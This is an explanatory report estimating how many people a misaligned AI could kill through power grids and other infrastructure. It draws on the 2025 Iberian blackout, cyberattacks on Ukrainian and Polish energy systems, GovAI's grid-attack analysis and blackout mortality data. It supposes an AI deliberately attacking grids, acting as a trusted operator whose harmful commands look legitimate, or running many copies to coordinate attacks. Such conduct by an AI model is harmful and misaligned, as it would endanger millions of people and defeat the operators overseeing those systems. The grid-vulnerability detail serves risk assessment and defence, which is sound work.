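# How many people a misaligned AI could harm through power grids, aviation, traffic and other infrastructure

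## What counts as harm through physical levers alone?

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Discussions of how such a system might hurt people usually focus on engineered germs, nuclear missiles or armed drones. A narrower possibility is harm through existing machines and networks, called *physical levers*. Power grids, aircraft, railway signals, dams, chemical plants and water works all depend to some degree on software, and all can injure people when they operate wrongly. An AI with no body or weapons of its own could reach them only by *indirect control*, which means influence through software, data or instructions to people.

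The question is how many people an AI could harm within hours to weeks if it tried to harm as many as it could. The AI can send data, commands and messages, but has no weapons, pathogens or robots. Because the question assumes the AI intends harm, the answer does not estimate how likely any AI is to try.

Some cases are borderline. A chemical plant counts as a physical lever because its tanks are already full and its valves already respond to commands, whereas an AI that designed a nerve agent and found someone to make it would be using a weapon. A car with driver-assistance software could fairly be called a robot, but it counts as a lever because someone bought it to get to work and it is already on the road. Talking a control-room operator into a wrong switching order also counts, but hiring gunmen does not.

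### Why leave out the pathogens and the missiles

Writers on AI risk tend to group attacks on infrastructure with weapons. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* listed a massive cyberattack on infrastructure alongside biological and chemical weapons as things a rogue AI might attempt. *What could an AI-caused existential catastrophe actually look like?*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists attacks on water, food or oxygen separately from autonomous, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Neither estimates how many people attacks on infrastructure could kill.

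Researchers have studied weapons more closely than infrastructure. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research institute RAND, describes how his team of three examined whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. They concluded that firing all of the world's 12,000-odd nuclear warheads would most likely leave survivors. Pathogens looked more dangerous. A single one that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination could probably kill nearly everyone if the AI could also reach the communities that isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of very potent greenhouse gases might make the planet uninhabitable.

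Any of these judgements can be disputed, but the possible tolls are enormous even where the team ruled out extinction. An estimate that added them to the toll from blackouts would mostly reflect pathogens and warheads. The routes also call for different defences, since grid engineers and air traffic controllers can do little about a virus. And the evidence is better for infrastructure, because power cuts, crashes and dam failures happen regularly and investigators write reports on them, while there is no such record for engineered pandemics.

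A RAND exercise illustrates the problem with studying several routes to harm together. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a tabletop game in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. The players first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, then learned about a week later in game time that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out. Many of them thought such an attack could fatally compromise current systems, and they wanted backups for critical infrastructure. The exercise is useful evidence of what officials would want to know in a crisis. But the agents commanded robots and drones as well as water and power supplies, so the exercise cannot show how much of the danger came from the water and power.

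The time limit also excludes deaths after the first month. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, replied to Vermeer in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argued that an AI that had already taken control would be in no hurry, and that killing a population under its control would not require advanced technology. This is a good objection to inferring from a low toll in the first month that the danger is low. It does not change that toll, which is the narrower quantity estimated here.

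### Outsider, tool, operator

How far an AI gets depends heavily on where it starts. An outsider has a network connection but no authority over any system, so it has to break in. Getting into a utility's office network takes it only part of the way to the machinery. It then has to understand equipment that differs from one plant to the next, while the people who work there may notice that something is wrong. Control systems were once harder to reach. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that they used to stand alone and run on specialised hardware, and that the low-cost standard networking now replacing that hardware leaves them much less isolated from the outside world.

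An AI may instead already be inside, as a tool with limited permissions. A utility might use one to forecast tomorrow's demand, summarise alarms or draft maintenance schedules. Such a system sees real data but cannot throw a switch, so it can do harm only if someone acts on a wrong forecast or installs flawed code. It is uncertain how reliably that person would catch the problem, since people probably check a tool's answers less closely after it has been right many times.

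In the third position, the AI is an operator that people have put in charge, with authority to change settings, switch lines or route traffic without asking. It doesn't need to break in, and its commands look legitimate because it is authorized to give them. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that the risks from unintended failures rise as AI systems become more embedded in essential infrastructure. Whether an operator that causes harm deliberately could do far more damage than an outsider is a large, separate question.

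Vermeer's article in Scientific American lists four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity: the goal of doing so, control over the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it is doing, and the ability to keep running once no humans are left to support it. The last matters for extinction but hardly at all for harm within weeks, because the AI does not need to keep running after it switches off the power stations. Outsiders and operators differ mostly in their control over the physical systems.

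### From software to machinery

An industrial control system is the set of computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. Its basic unit is the control loop, which NIST describes in terms of sensors, controllers and actuators. A sensor measures a physical quantity, such as the water level in a tank. A controller compares the reading with a set point, the level operators want, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker, switch or motor, makes the correction. The loop then repeats, and each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process.

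Operators work at the level above, where they watch the process on screens and change set points. For equipment spread over a wide area, such as pipelines, railways and power lines, a control centre collects readings from remote sites and sends instructions back. In one of the guide's examples, it does this every 5 or 60 seconds. In another, a rail control system stops a train before it enters a flooded or occupied section of track. Harm through software therefore results from a false reading, a wrong set point or a wrong command in a system that would otherwise have worked.

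Most dangerous equipment has further protection that works without the control centre. A protective relay on a power line measures the current and opens a breaker when the current goes out of range. Most relays can do this using their own local programming, without outside instructions. Chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants commonly have a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and actuators, that brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed threshold. Some protection involves no software. A mechanical relief valve, for example, opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the control screens show. Operators may also have plain gauges and valves they can turn by hand, although someone may have to drive to a remote site to turn them.

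An AI that wants to injure people therefore has to get past several layers, and the case for a low death toll depends largely on the claim that they would all have to fail together. That claim is less certain for some modern designs, which let the safety system communicate with the ordinary controls or put both in one device. Engineers traditionally kept the two physically separate, and NIST cautions that combining them could give a sophisticated attacker access to both. The NIST guide also describes good practice but gives no figure for how many plants follow it.

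### What fail-safe design protects

Equipment is fail-safe when a fault leaves it in a harmless state, which usually means stopped. For example, if the cable that works the arm of an old railway semaphore snaps, the arm returns to "danger" and trains halt. Lifts are similar, with brakes that need power to stay off.

The safe state for a machine is usually stopped, but the exceptions matter a good deal for the estimate. *Vital System Automation* (1988), the part of the US Code of Federal Regulations that covers automatic machinery on ships, defines failsafe as automatic reversion to a "pre-determined design state of least critical consequence". That state is closed for a burner valve, open or "as is" for a cooling water valve, and "as is" for propulsion speed. The rules also forbid an automatic shutdown that would stop the ship's propulsion if milder limits on the machinery would be a safe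 alternative. A ship adrift in a busy channel can still cause harm. Stopping is also dangerous for an aircraft in flight or a ventilator in intensive care, so these have to keep working after a fault, a property that engineers call fail-operational.

When a power grid's relays open, they protect the lines and transformers but cut off the customers' supply. For people who rely on heating, pumped water or medical devices, the danger begins with the outage. In this way, fail-safe design often replaces a sudden hazard with a slow one, and a count of deaths on the day of the event will miss much of the harm.

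Fail-safe design is also limited because it deals with faults rather than deliberate misuse. A valve that closes when it loses its signal will still open on a valid command, even if opening it is dangerous. NIST similarly notes that control systems have many spare components, but that these may not be enough against a malicious attack.

### How to count the harm

Harm includes injury, but countries record deaths more consistently, so the estimates rely mostly on deaths. *Immediate deaths* are those caused directly by an event such as a crash, explosion or flood, and investigators can usually list them by name. *Excess deaths* are deaths above the number expected for that place and time of year. This count includes, for example, a heart patient who dies in an overheated flat during a blackout and whose death certificate doesn't mention electricity. Excess deaths normally include the immediate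 ones, so adding the two would count some people twice.

To compare outages of different sizes one also needs a unit of exposure. A *person-day* is one person without a service for one day. If ten million people lose power for three days, that makes 30 million person-days. The basic estimate is then:

deaths = people exposed × duration × added death rate

The added rate is the increase over normal mortality. At 8 deaths per 1,000 people a year, which is close to the world average, a country of 100 million has about 800,000 deaths a year, or about 2,200 a day. That is 22 deaths per million person-days when the power is on, though a country with an older population would have more. Chance alone moves a daily count of that size up or down by about 50, and weather and influenza move it further, so a small effect can easily go unnoticed in national figures.

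Some invented numbers show how the formula behaves. The percentages are placeholders and come from no study.

| People exposed | Duration | Rise in death rate | Added deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3 days | 10% | about 70 |
| 100 million | 14 days | 10% | about 3,100 |
| 100 million | 14 days | 100% | about 31,000 |

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million fatalities as an example of the harm that makes a risk catastrophic. For a two-week blackout affecting 100 million people to kill three million of them, the added death rate would have to be nearly a hundred times the normal one. The blackout would have to be much more lethal than a loss of power sounds, or the harm would have to come from something else.

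The formula's main weakness is that it treats the added rate as constant. On the first evening of a power cut, most people are in no danger, but a few who depend on electrical equipment at home are in great danger. As the days pass, batteries run down, water pressure may drop, and hospitals use up their generator fuel. Ten days without power can therefore kill more than ten times as many people as one day. Other changes reduce the harm, as people move in with relatives, crews restore power to some districts before others, and help arrives. Weather can matter more than all of these changes, because a power cut that is a nuisance in a mild spring is deadly in a hard frost or a heatwave. A careful estimate uses a separate number of people and a separate rate for each day, then adds up the results. The formula does not work for crashes, where the estimate depends on the number of vehicles, the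 number of people aboard and the share of them who die.

Traffic deaths provide a second comparison. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026), put them at 1.16 million in 2025, or about 3,200 a day worldwide. A country of 100 million people with the average death rate would have just under 40 a day. The two-week blackout in the middle row of the table, which leaves 100 million people without power, would kill about as many people as traffic kills worldwide in one day.

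## How does a power grid fail, and how large a blackout could be caused from a distance?

Blackouts affecting more than 100 million people have already happened. In July 2012, a grid collapse in northern and eastern India cut the supply to states with over 600 million inhabitants, although many of them had no electricity before the collapse. Operators restored most of the supply within about a day. Blackouts that last for weeks usually follow hurricanes or ice storms, which break equipment over a smaller area. No recorded blackout has left 100 million people without power for two weeks. To cause one, an AI would have to start a very large failure, which may be easier than it sounds, and then keep it going, which is much harder.

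### Frequency, voltage and protection

A large grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. All the big generators on a European grid turn in step, at a speed that makes the current alternate 50 times a second (60 in North America). If a power station suddenly stops supplying power, the other generators cover the gap with energy from their own rotation, so they slow down slightly and this frequency falls across the whole grid. Reserve plants then raise their output. Operators in continental Europe keep enough reserve for the sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts (MW), about what two or three large nuclear reactors produce. If the reserve falls short, relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers to keep the power on for the rest, which engineers call load shedding.

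Voltage differs from place to place and is harder to manage. It depends largely on *reactive power*, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth between equipment without doing any work. Feeding reactive power into the grid raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A long high-voltage line absorbs reactive power when heavily loaded and produces it when lightly loaded, so voltage can climb too high on a mild, sunny day when the lines carry little power. Operators bring the voltage down by switching on shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, or by having power stations absorb more.

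Protective relays respond to voltage and frequency as well as current, and when they disconnect a generator, line or transformer, the rest of the grid has to operate without it. In a cascading failure, each part that disconnects overloads or destabilises the next. The blackout of 14 August 2003 in the north-eastern United States and Canada spread this way. Several high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees and disconnected, and the lines that took over their load became overloaded and disconnected too. The alarm software in the local control room had stopped working, so the operators did not realise how serious the problem was until it was too late. About 50 million people lost power. The blackout was not caused by an attack, but it shows that a grid can fail while its equipment still works if its operators lack accurate information.

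Operators guard against cascades by running the grid so that it can survive the loss of any one line, generator or transformer, a rule called N-1. An attacker therefore has to disable several parts at nearly the same time, or strike when the grid is weaker than its operators believe.

Geography also limits the size of a blackout, because a collapse rarely spreads beyond one *synchronous area*, a region whose generators turn in step. The mainland United States has three, the Eastern, Western and Texas interconnections. Direct-current links between them can carry a controlled amount of power without forcing the two sides into step, so a collapse in the East would not spread to the West, and blacking out the whole mainland would take three separate collapses.

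### Twenty-seven seconds in Spain

The best-documented recent grid collapse began in southern Spain just after 12:30 pm on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate it, led by engineers from two countries the blackout did not affect. The panel published its conclusions in March 2026. The accompanying briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the blackout as the most severe in Europe for over 20 years and the first caused by too much voltage.

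Oscillations, in which power swings back and forth between parts of a grid, began half an hour earlier. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* summarises the panel's earlier, factual report. The first oscillation began at 12:03 and mainly affected Spain and Portugal. The second began at 12:19 and ran across the continent. Operators cut exports from Spain to France, changed the settings of the direct-current link between the two countries and brought additional lines into service in the south. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) reports 11 such lines. These steps calmed the oscillations but also left each line carrying less power, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because voltage was low during the swings. By 12:32, about 58 percent of the reactor capacity was switched on. The rest had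 to be switched on manually, and there was no time to do so.

At 12:32 the grid still looked healthy, with the voltage on its main 400-kilovolt (kV) lines below 420 kV. Over the next minute, small wind and solar plants with a combined output of 208 MW dropped out. Demand on the local networks also rose by about 317 MW, perhaps because rooftop solar panels were switching themselves off. Then the larger losses began:

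| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | An overvoltage relay disconnects a transformer in the Granada region, and 355 MW of wind and solar power goes with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz drop out (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces drop out (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | Relays open the alternating-current lines to France, just after the link to Morocco has gone |
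| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the Iberian grid is dead |

The three losses in the table that set off the collapse add up to about 2,000 MW, well within the 3,000 MW that European reserves can cover, so the grid should have survived the missing power alone. But some of the plants that dropped out had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage, which caused other plants to disconnect. Most Spanish wind and solar plants could not help control the voltage, because they absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional power stations did not absorb as much as the rules required. Spain also allowed its 400 kV lines to run at up to 435 kV, against 420 kV in Portugal, which left little room below the level at which generators disconnect.

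Some of the protection made things worse. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that at least ten of the disconnections violated requirements, and that some relays acted immediately on brief surges that the plants should have stayed connected through. Load shedding failed because disconnecting customers helps when frequency is falling but does not lower voltage, and the lightly loaded lines that remain can raise voltage further.

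The 2025 Iberian blackout happened too fast for people to intervene. The voltage in Spain stayed more than 10 percent above its nominal value for 16 seconds. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reproduces a passage of the final report explaining that Europe's incident rules count a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. Spain lost all 25,638 MW of its load and Portugal all 5,900 MW. France lost about 7 MW, and one of its nuclear power stations disconnected, but the rest of Europe was almost unaffected. The relays that opened the lines to France cut the Iberian grid off from its neighbours and also kept the blackout from spreading across France.

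A disturbance equal to about 8 percent of Spanish demand blacked out two countries on a day with no storm and no attacker, which is evidence that a large blackout does not always take a large effort. An AI might try to trigger a blackout in a grid that was already this vulnerable, but it would first have to recognise the vulnerability. The people running the Spanish grid had far better data than any outsider and did not see it, and the panel needed more than ten months to explain it. An attacker could instead make repeated attempts without knowing whether the grid was vulnerable, but each failure would leave evidence for defenders to find.

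Engineers can also fix this weakness. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel's recommendations rely on technology that operators can already deploy. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) presents a method for checking in advance whether the next disturbance could push the voltage past the relays' settings before the controls respond. In simulations, including one of a grid with the same failure mechanism as Spain's, the method caught every event that led to a second disconnection within the relays' time window. To get the same result on a real grid, an operator would need accurate data on thousands of relays.

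### How the lights came back within a day

A dead grid is difficult to restart because most power stations need electricity from the grid to run their pumps, fans and control systems. In a black start, operators begin with the few stations that can start without an outside supply, often hydroelectric plants with a small diesel generator or battery. Each of these stations energises a nearby line, then supplies some customers and the next power station. Together they form an island, a small separate grid that has to balance its own supply and demand. Connecting too large a block of customers can shut it down again. Operators enlarge the islands, match their frequencies and join them.

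Spain and Portugal had help from neighbours whose grids were still running. ENTSO-E (2025), in a preliminary chronology, records that operators re-energised the first line from France at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, and the link from Morocco at 13:04. By about 13:30 several Spanish hydro plants had begun black starts. Recovery began later in Portugal, where the two black-start stations failed at first and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26. The first line from Spain to Portugal came back at 18:36. Portugal's transmission grid was complete again at 00:22, and Spain's at about 04:00. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that 99.95 percent of demand was back by 07:00.

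Several factors kept the restoration to about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Relays had disconnected the generators and transformers before the high voltage could ruin them, so little needed repair. France and Morocco could supply power. The operators still had control systems they could trust and enough communications to coordinate the work. An attacker who wanted the blackout to last a week would have had to remove at least one of these advantages and keep it from returning. Failed black starts in Portugal suggest that restoration has less margin than these times imply, and the panel recommended regular tests.

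### What attackers have managed so far

The first confirmed blackout from a cyberattack took place in western Ukraine on 23 December 2015. The attackers took over the control systems of three regional distribution companies and opened breakers at about 30 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for between one and six hours, according to a US government team that later visited Ukraine. Crews restored power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, but the companies then ran parts of their networks without full remote control for some time.

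A second attack, on 17 December 2016, hit a single transmission substation near Kyiv and cut roughly a fifth of the city's consumption for about an hour. Staff again restored the supply by hand. Dragos, an industrial security company, argued in 2019 that the attackers had probably also meant to cause physical damage once power came back, but had failed. If Dragos is right, this failed attempt is more worrying than the outage itself, because damaged equipment would have kept the power off for much longer than opened breakers did.

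The most recent large case was in Poland on 29 December 2025, during cold and snowy weather. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, describes attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska compared the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. But they failed to affect energy generation or distribution, according to Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026).

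That account was incomplete. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August, disclosed another December attack, on a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. Operators reacted quickly, the outage was short, and nobody lost heating. It is still unclear who was responsible for the campaign. CERT Polska blamed a group that analysts link to Russia's security service, the FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed it with moderate confidence to a different group, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.

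A smaller British case lasted longer. Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* relays a Telegraph report that hackers linked to Iran took a power station offline for four days in the summer of 2026. The plant was so small that a government source called it "less than a rounding error" compared with the grid's capacity, and national supply did not suffer. The authorities have not named the plant, so outsiders cannot check much of this. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that the United States had had no large-scale grid breach as of March 2026, although a senior energy official told McDonnell that the threat was growing.

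Attackers have repeatedly reached the machinery, but the largest outage they achieved lasted an afternoon. These cases are limited evidence of how large an outage could be, because there are few of them and most were operations by states or groups linked to them, which may have had reasons to hold back. The outages were short partly because Ukrainian crews could operate the network's switches by hand. A utility with more automation and fewer field staff may take longer to restore power. An attack of the same size could also affect more people in a densely populated area. A study in the journal *Risk Analysis*, described by UK Construction Media, modelled attacks on London about the size of the first Ukrainian one and found that they could affect 1.5 million people. Estimated losses ranged from £20.6 million with four substations disabled to £111.4 million with 14 disabled.

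### What a $100 billion attack would take

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* gives the most direct estimate of how far these attacks are from a catastrophe. Matthew van der Merwe wrote it for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, in July 2026. He estimated that a blackout would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. By his estimate, that is about ten thousand times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

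In the scenario, 100 million people lose power for seven days, which makes 700 million person-days. In Ukraine in 2015, 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours, or about 9,000 to 56,000 customer-days. A customer is a metered connection, usually a household or a business. At an assumed 2.5 people per connection, the Ukrainian blackout comes to between 23,000 and 140,000 person-days, so the scenario is 5,000 to 30,000 times larger. It would still be thousands of times larger under any reasonable assumption about household size.

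| Event | Reach | Duration | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 225,000 customers | 1–6 hours | 23,000–140,000 person-days |
| Iberia, 2025 | about 60 million people | up to 16 hours | under 40 million person-days |
| GovAI's $100 billion attack | 100 million people | about 7 days | 700 million person-days |

The Iberian row uses an estimate from FAU (2025), a German university, that 60 million people were affected. The row gives an upper limit because many districts got their power back long before the last one did. Even so, an accident was perhaps 20 or 40 times smaller than the $100 billion scenario, while the worst deliberate attack was thousands of times smaller.

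Van der Merwe examined two ways of causing such a blackout. An attacker could physically damage critical equipment, so that operators had nothing to restart, or trigger a cascade and then repeatedly disrupt restoration for a week. He found no single technical obstacle that would rule out either. The main constraint appeared to be organisational, because an attacker would have to coordinate many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets. Utilities run different equipment, so knowing how to disable one site only partly helps with the next. Some of the attacks have to succeed at about the same time, and discovery of the attack at one site can alert all the others.

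He concluded that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for expensive safety measures aimed at this threat. An AI that could help low-skilled attackers cause that much damage would probably pose more serious dangers in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, but fear of retaliation or escalation seems to hold them back outside a war. It is therefore unclear how much AI assistance would add to the risk from them.

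Attacks causing $10 billion in damage looked qualitatively easier to him, and he thought they might make a more useful threshold. NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, did about that much damage. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, John Halstead, also of GovAI, calls it potentially the costliest cyberattack in history. At the same cost per person-day, $10 billion would correspond to 70 million person-days, for example ten million people without power for a week or 70 million for one day. In practice the cost per person-day would vary, since the seventh day without power does more damage than the first. But the Iberian accident may have come to a third or a half of that, so the lower threshold is hard to dismiss.

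Other modellers have assumed an even smaller blackout. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a scenario in which one of the world's leading cyber institutions prepares to sabotage a large part of the US grid. The sabotage cuts off between 3,000 and 5,000 MW of demand, and about one million customers lose power. The imagined attacker deliberately limits the damage to billions of dollars to avoid provoking an all-out response, so one million customers is not an upper limit on what such an institution could do.

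All of this work concerns people who use AI, whereas fear of retaliation might not restrain a misaligned AI acting alone. And if the main obstacle is coordinating many skilled workers, an AI that could run that many copies of itself would have an advantage over any human team. This is the strongest reason to doubt that the historical record will remain a good guide. But the AI would still have to learn how each site works, stay hidden at all of them, and stop crews who can drive to a substation and operate it by hand. Whether dozens of such attempts could succeed together depends on how independent their chances of success are.

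### Two older scenarios

In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies published *Business Blackout*, a scenario meant to help insurers test whether they could pay the claims from a large blackout. In the scenario, as summarised by Insurance Journal, hackers destabilise the grid in the north-eastern United States and physically damage 50 of the region's nearly 700 generators. The attack cuts power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC. Some areas have electricity again within a day, while others wait for weeks. The US economy loses $243 billion in the mildest version and about $1 trillion in the worst.

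This scenario seems very close to van der Merwe's and affects almost the same number of people. The losses are much higher, at about $2,600 per person affected even in the mildest version, compared with $1,000 in his, partly because broken generators keep the power off for longer in some places. The scenario assumes that the attack succeeds in making the generators fail, so it can't be used to estimate how likely such an attack is to work. The report described the event as improbable but technologically possible.

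Reactions to the scenario differed. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted that only 10 percent of the targeted generators had to fail to cause a widespread blackout, and judged that existing security measures were unlikely to stop a determined and capable adversary. *Quantifying Improbability*, a 2018 study by Susan Lee, Michael Moskowitz and Jane Pinelis of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, also examined the scenario. Another study from the laboratory, *Resilience for Grid Security Emergencies*, cites it. As its title suggests, an insurer's stress test leaves open how improbable the scenario is. An attacker would have to get into the generators' controls and damage the generators at 50 plants before anybody disconnected the rest, and might have to make far more attempts than the 10 percent that succeed.

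The other scenario is the loss of several substations at once. In March 2014 the Wall Street Journal reported on an unpublished analysis by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the US energy regulator. Its engineers had modelled the flow of power and concluded that losing nine critical substations at the same time on a hot summer day could black out the country from coast to coast. The concern at the time was an armed attack like the one a year earlier, when gunmen disabled 17 transformers at a California substation.

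The commission never published the analysis, so outsiders cannot test its assumptions. Some federal officials thought that it overstated the danger, and an Energy Department official argued that grids are resilient and that disabling so many sites would be difficult. The Californian case gives them some support. Operators routed power around the damaged substation, no large blackout followed, and repairs took 27 days. But the N-1 rule prepares a grid for the loss of one substation, and the analysis considered the loss of nine. It also assumed a day of peak demand, when lines have little spare capacity. An attacker who could strike only in spring would probably face a grid with more spare capacity, although the Iberian blackout showed that grids can also fail on mild days.

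The UK Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack*, an entry in the national risk register, describes a reasonable worst case in which the whole country loses power in winter and everyone without a backup generator is cut off at once. Like the Lloyd's scenario, this is meant for planning and is not a forecast, but it suggests that officials consider the loss of an entire national grid possible enough to prepare for.

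### Why broken transformers matter so much

A blackout can last much longer if transformers are broken than if breakers are opened, because the breakers only need to be closed again. Large power transformers raise voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it for local use. Manufacturers build most of them to order for a particular site, and only a limited number of factories can make the largest ones. A large transformer can weigh several hundred tonnes, so moving it may take a special railway wagon and weeks of planning.

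Replacing a transformer now takes longer because demand for electrical equipment has grown. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, put the average wait in the United States in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks (about two and a half years) for a power transformer, and 144 weeks for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid. These are waits for ordinary orders, and in an emergency manufacturers would presumably serve the affected utilities first. Utilities also keep some spares and have arrangements for sharing them, but nobody knows how well those arrangements would work if dozens of transformers failed in the same week.

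British experts disagree about how long the grid would take to recover even from a natural event such as a severe solar storm, which can damage transformers by driving stray currents through the grid. *How a blackout could put Britain four meals away from anarchy* reports that the British system operator expected to restore any affected areas "within a few hours at most" by switching power through other routes. According to the national risk register, recovery could take several months where transformers in remote coastal areas needed replacing. Both could be right, because those areas may have no other route for power.

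A two-year wait for equipment would not normally mean two years without electricity. Suppose a region of 100 million people lost enough transformers to cut its supply by a fifth. Its operators could share out the shortage by disconnecting each district for about five hours a day. That still adds up to 20 million person-days without power every day, but a home with power for 19 hours can keep its food cold and charge a medical device. A count of person-days does not distinguish these short outages from a continuous blackout affecting fewer people, though the difference matters for the number of deaths. The greater danger is damage so widespread that operators cannot put together a working grid.

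Remote commands alone can break some heavy equipment. In 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory used them to wreck a large diesel generator. But that was one machine under test conditions, and utilities have had almost twenty years to respond. Transformers and generators on a working grid usually have several layers of protection, some of it mechanical, and no confirmed cyberattack on a grid has yet destroyed a large transformer. Still, Van der Merwe did not find that physical damage was impossible. A judgement that it would be hard at one site is more reassuring when an attacker would have to damage many sites.

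### Do solar panels and batteries help?

Grids now contain many more small generators than they did in 2003, which makes a large blackout harder to cause in some ways and easier in others. A grid that relies on a thousand small plants loses little when one fails. The Polish attack reached more than 30 wind and solar farms without disrupting the electricity supply. Disabling the same number of large conventional power stations in one day could have caused a national emergency.

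However, small plants give an attacker more places to get in, and they tend to behave alike. If thousands of devices have the same settings, they can all disconnect at the same voltage, and the grid loses the equivalent of a large power station within a second or two. Something like this happened in Spain, where large numbers of rooftop and other solar installations below 1 MW switched themselves off. Digital Substation notes that local network operators could not see these installations' output in real time. A shared software fault, or one malicious instruction to many devices of the same make, might have a similar effect.

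Damián Cortinas, the president of ENTSO-E, said the problem in Iberia was voltage control, not renewable energy, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). The panel wants wind and solar plants to adjust their reactive power when the voltage changes, which modern equipment can do. With different settings, some of the plants that made the collapse worse could have helped prevent it.

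Batteries probably reduce the danger overall. They can respond to a fall in frequency in a fraction of a second, and suitably equipped ones can help with a black start. They also mean that fewer people lose power in a blackout, because a hospital or home with its own battery has power for hours, or for days if solar panels can recharge it. Most rooftop systems do not provide this today, because ordinary solar equipment switches off in a blackout to protect the crews repairing the lines. A household needs extra equipment to run on its own, and the people who depend most on electricity at home may not be able to afford it.

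## How many people die when the power stays off?

A blackout the size of the one in the GovAI scenario, which leaves 100 million people without power for a week, would probably kill between 5,000 and 20,000 people at the death rates seen in recent blackouts. The toll would probably be near the lower end of that range in mild weather and near the upper end in hard frost. A severe heatwave could push it higher, though it is unclear by how much. An official count would probably miss most of these deaths.

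### How a blackout kills

A winter storm hit Texas in February 2021 and much of the state lost power for days. The official list of the dead, which Insurance Journal (2022) reproduces, is a good guide to the causes:

| Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Hypothermia | 161 |
| Existing illness made worse | 25 |
| Road accidents | 22 |
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | 19 |
| Fire | 10 |
| Falls | 9 |

Of the 161 people who died of cold, 125 were aged 60 or over. The deaths from existing illness include people who could not get dialysis or oxygen. Icy roads would have killed some drivers even with the power on, so the count includes some deaths that the blackout did not cause. In a summer blackout, people would die from heat instead of cold.

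Carbon monoxide poisoning is one of the quickest causes of death in a blackout. People run a generator or burn fuel indoors for light or warmth, and the gas builds up within hours. A 5.5-kilowatt generator gives off as much carbon monoxide as six cars, according to *Carbon Monoxide Poisoning and Flooding*, and portable generators account for up to 76 percent of carbon monoxide deaths in disasters. Candles start fires just as quickly. Poisonings and fires caused four of the eight deaths that the authorities attributed to the Iberian blackout of April 2025, which lasted about ten hours.

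Home medical equipment also stops within hours, once its batteries run down. The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* estimates that 7.6 percent of New York households include someone who uses such equipment, and nearly 17 percent in some neighbourhoods. Many of these people use devices such as nebulisers, which turn medicine into a mist for people with asthma, and would probably survive a night without them. A smaller group is in immediate danger because they depend on equipment such as ventilators and oxygen supplies. *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations* notes that more than 3 percent of older Americans depend on such equipment at home.

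Other deaths happen because buildings and city services stop working. When New York lost power in August 2003, lifts and refrigerators stopped, as did the pumps that supply drinking water in buildings with more than six floors, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. Rescuers freed people from lifts about 800 times. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* summarises researchers' theories about why more people died than usual: frail people had to climb stairs and walk further, ambulances took longer to arrive, and pharmacies closed.

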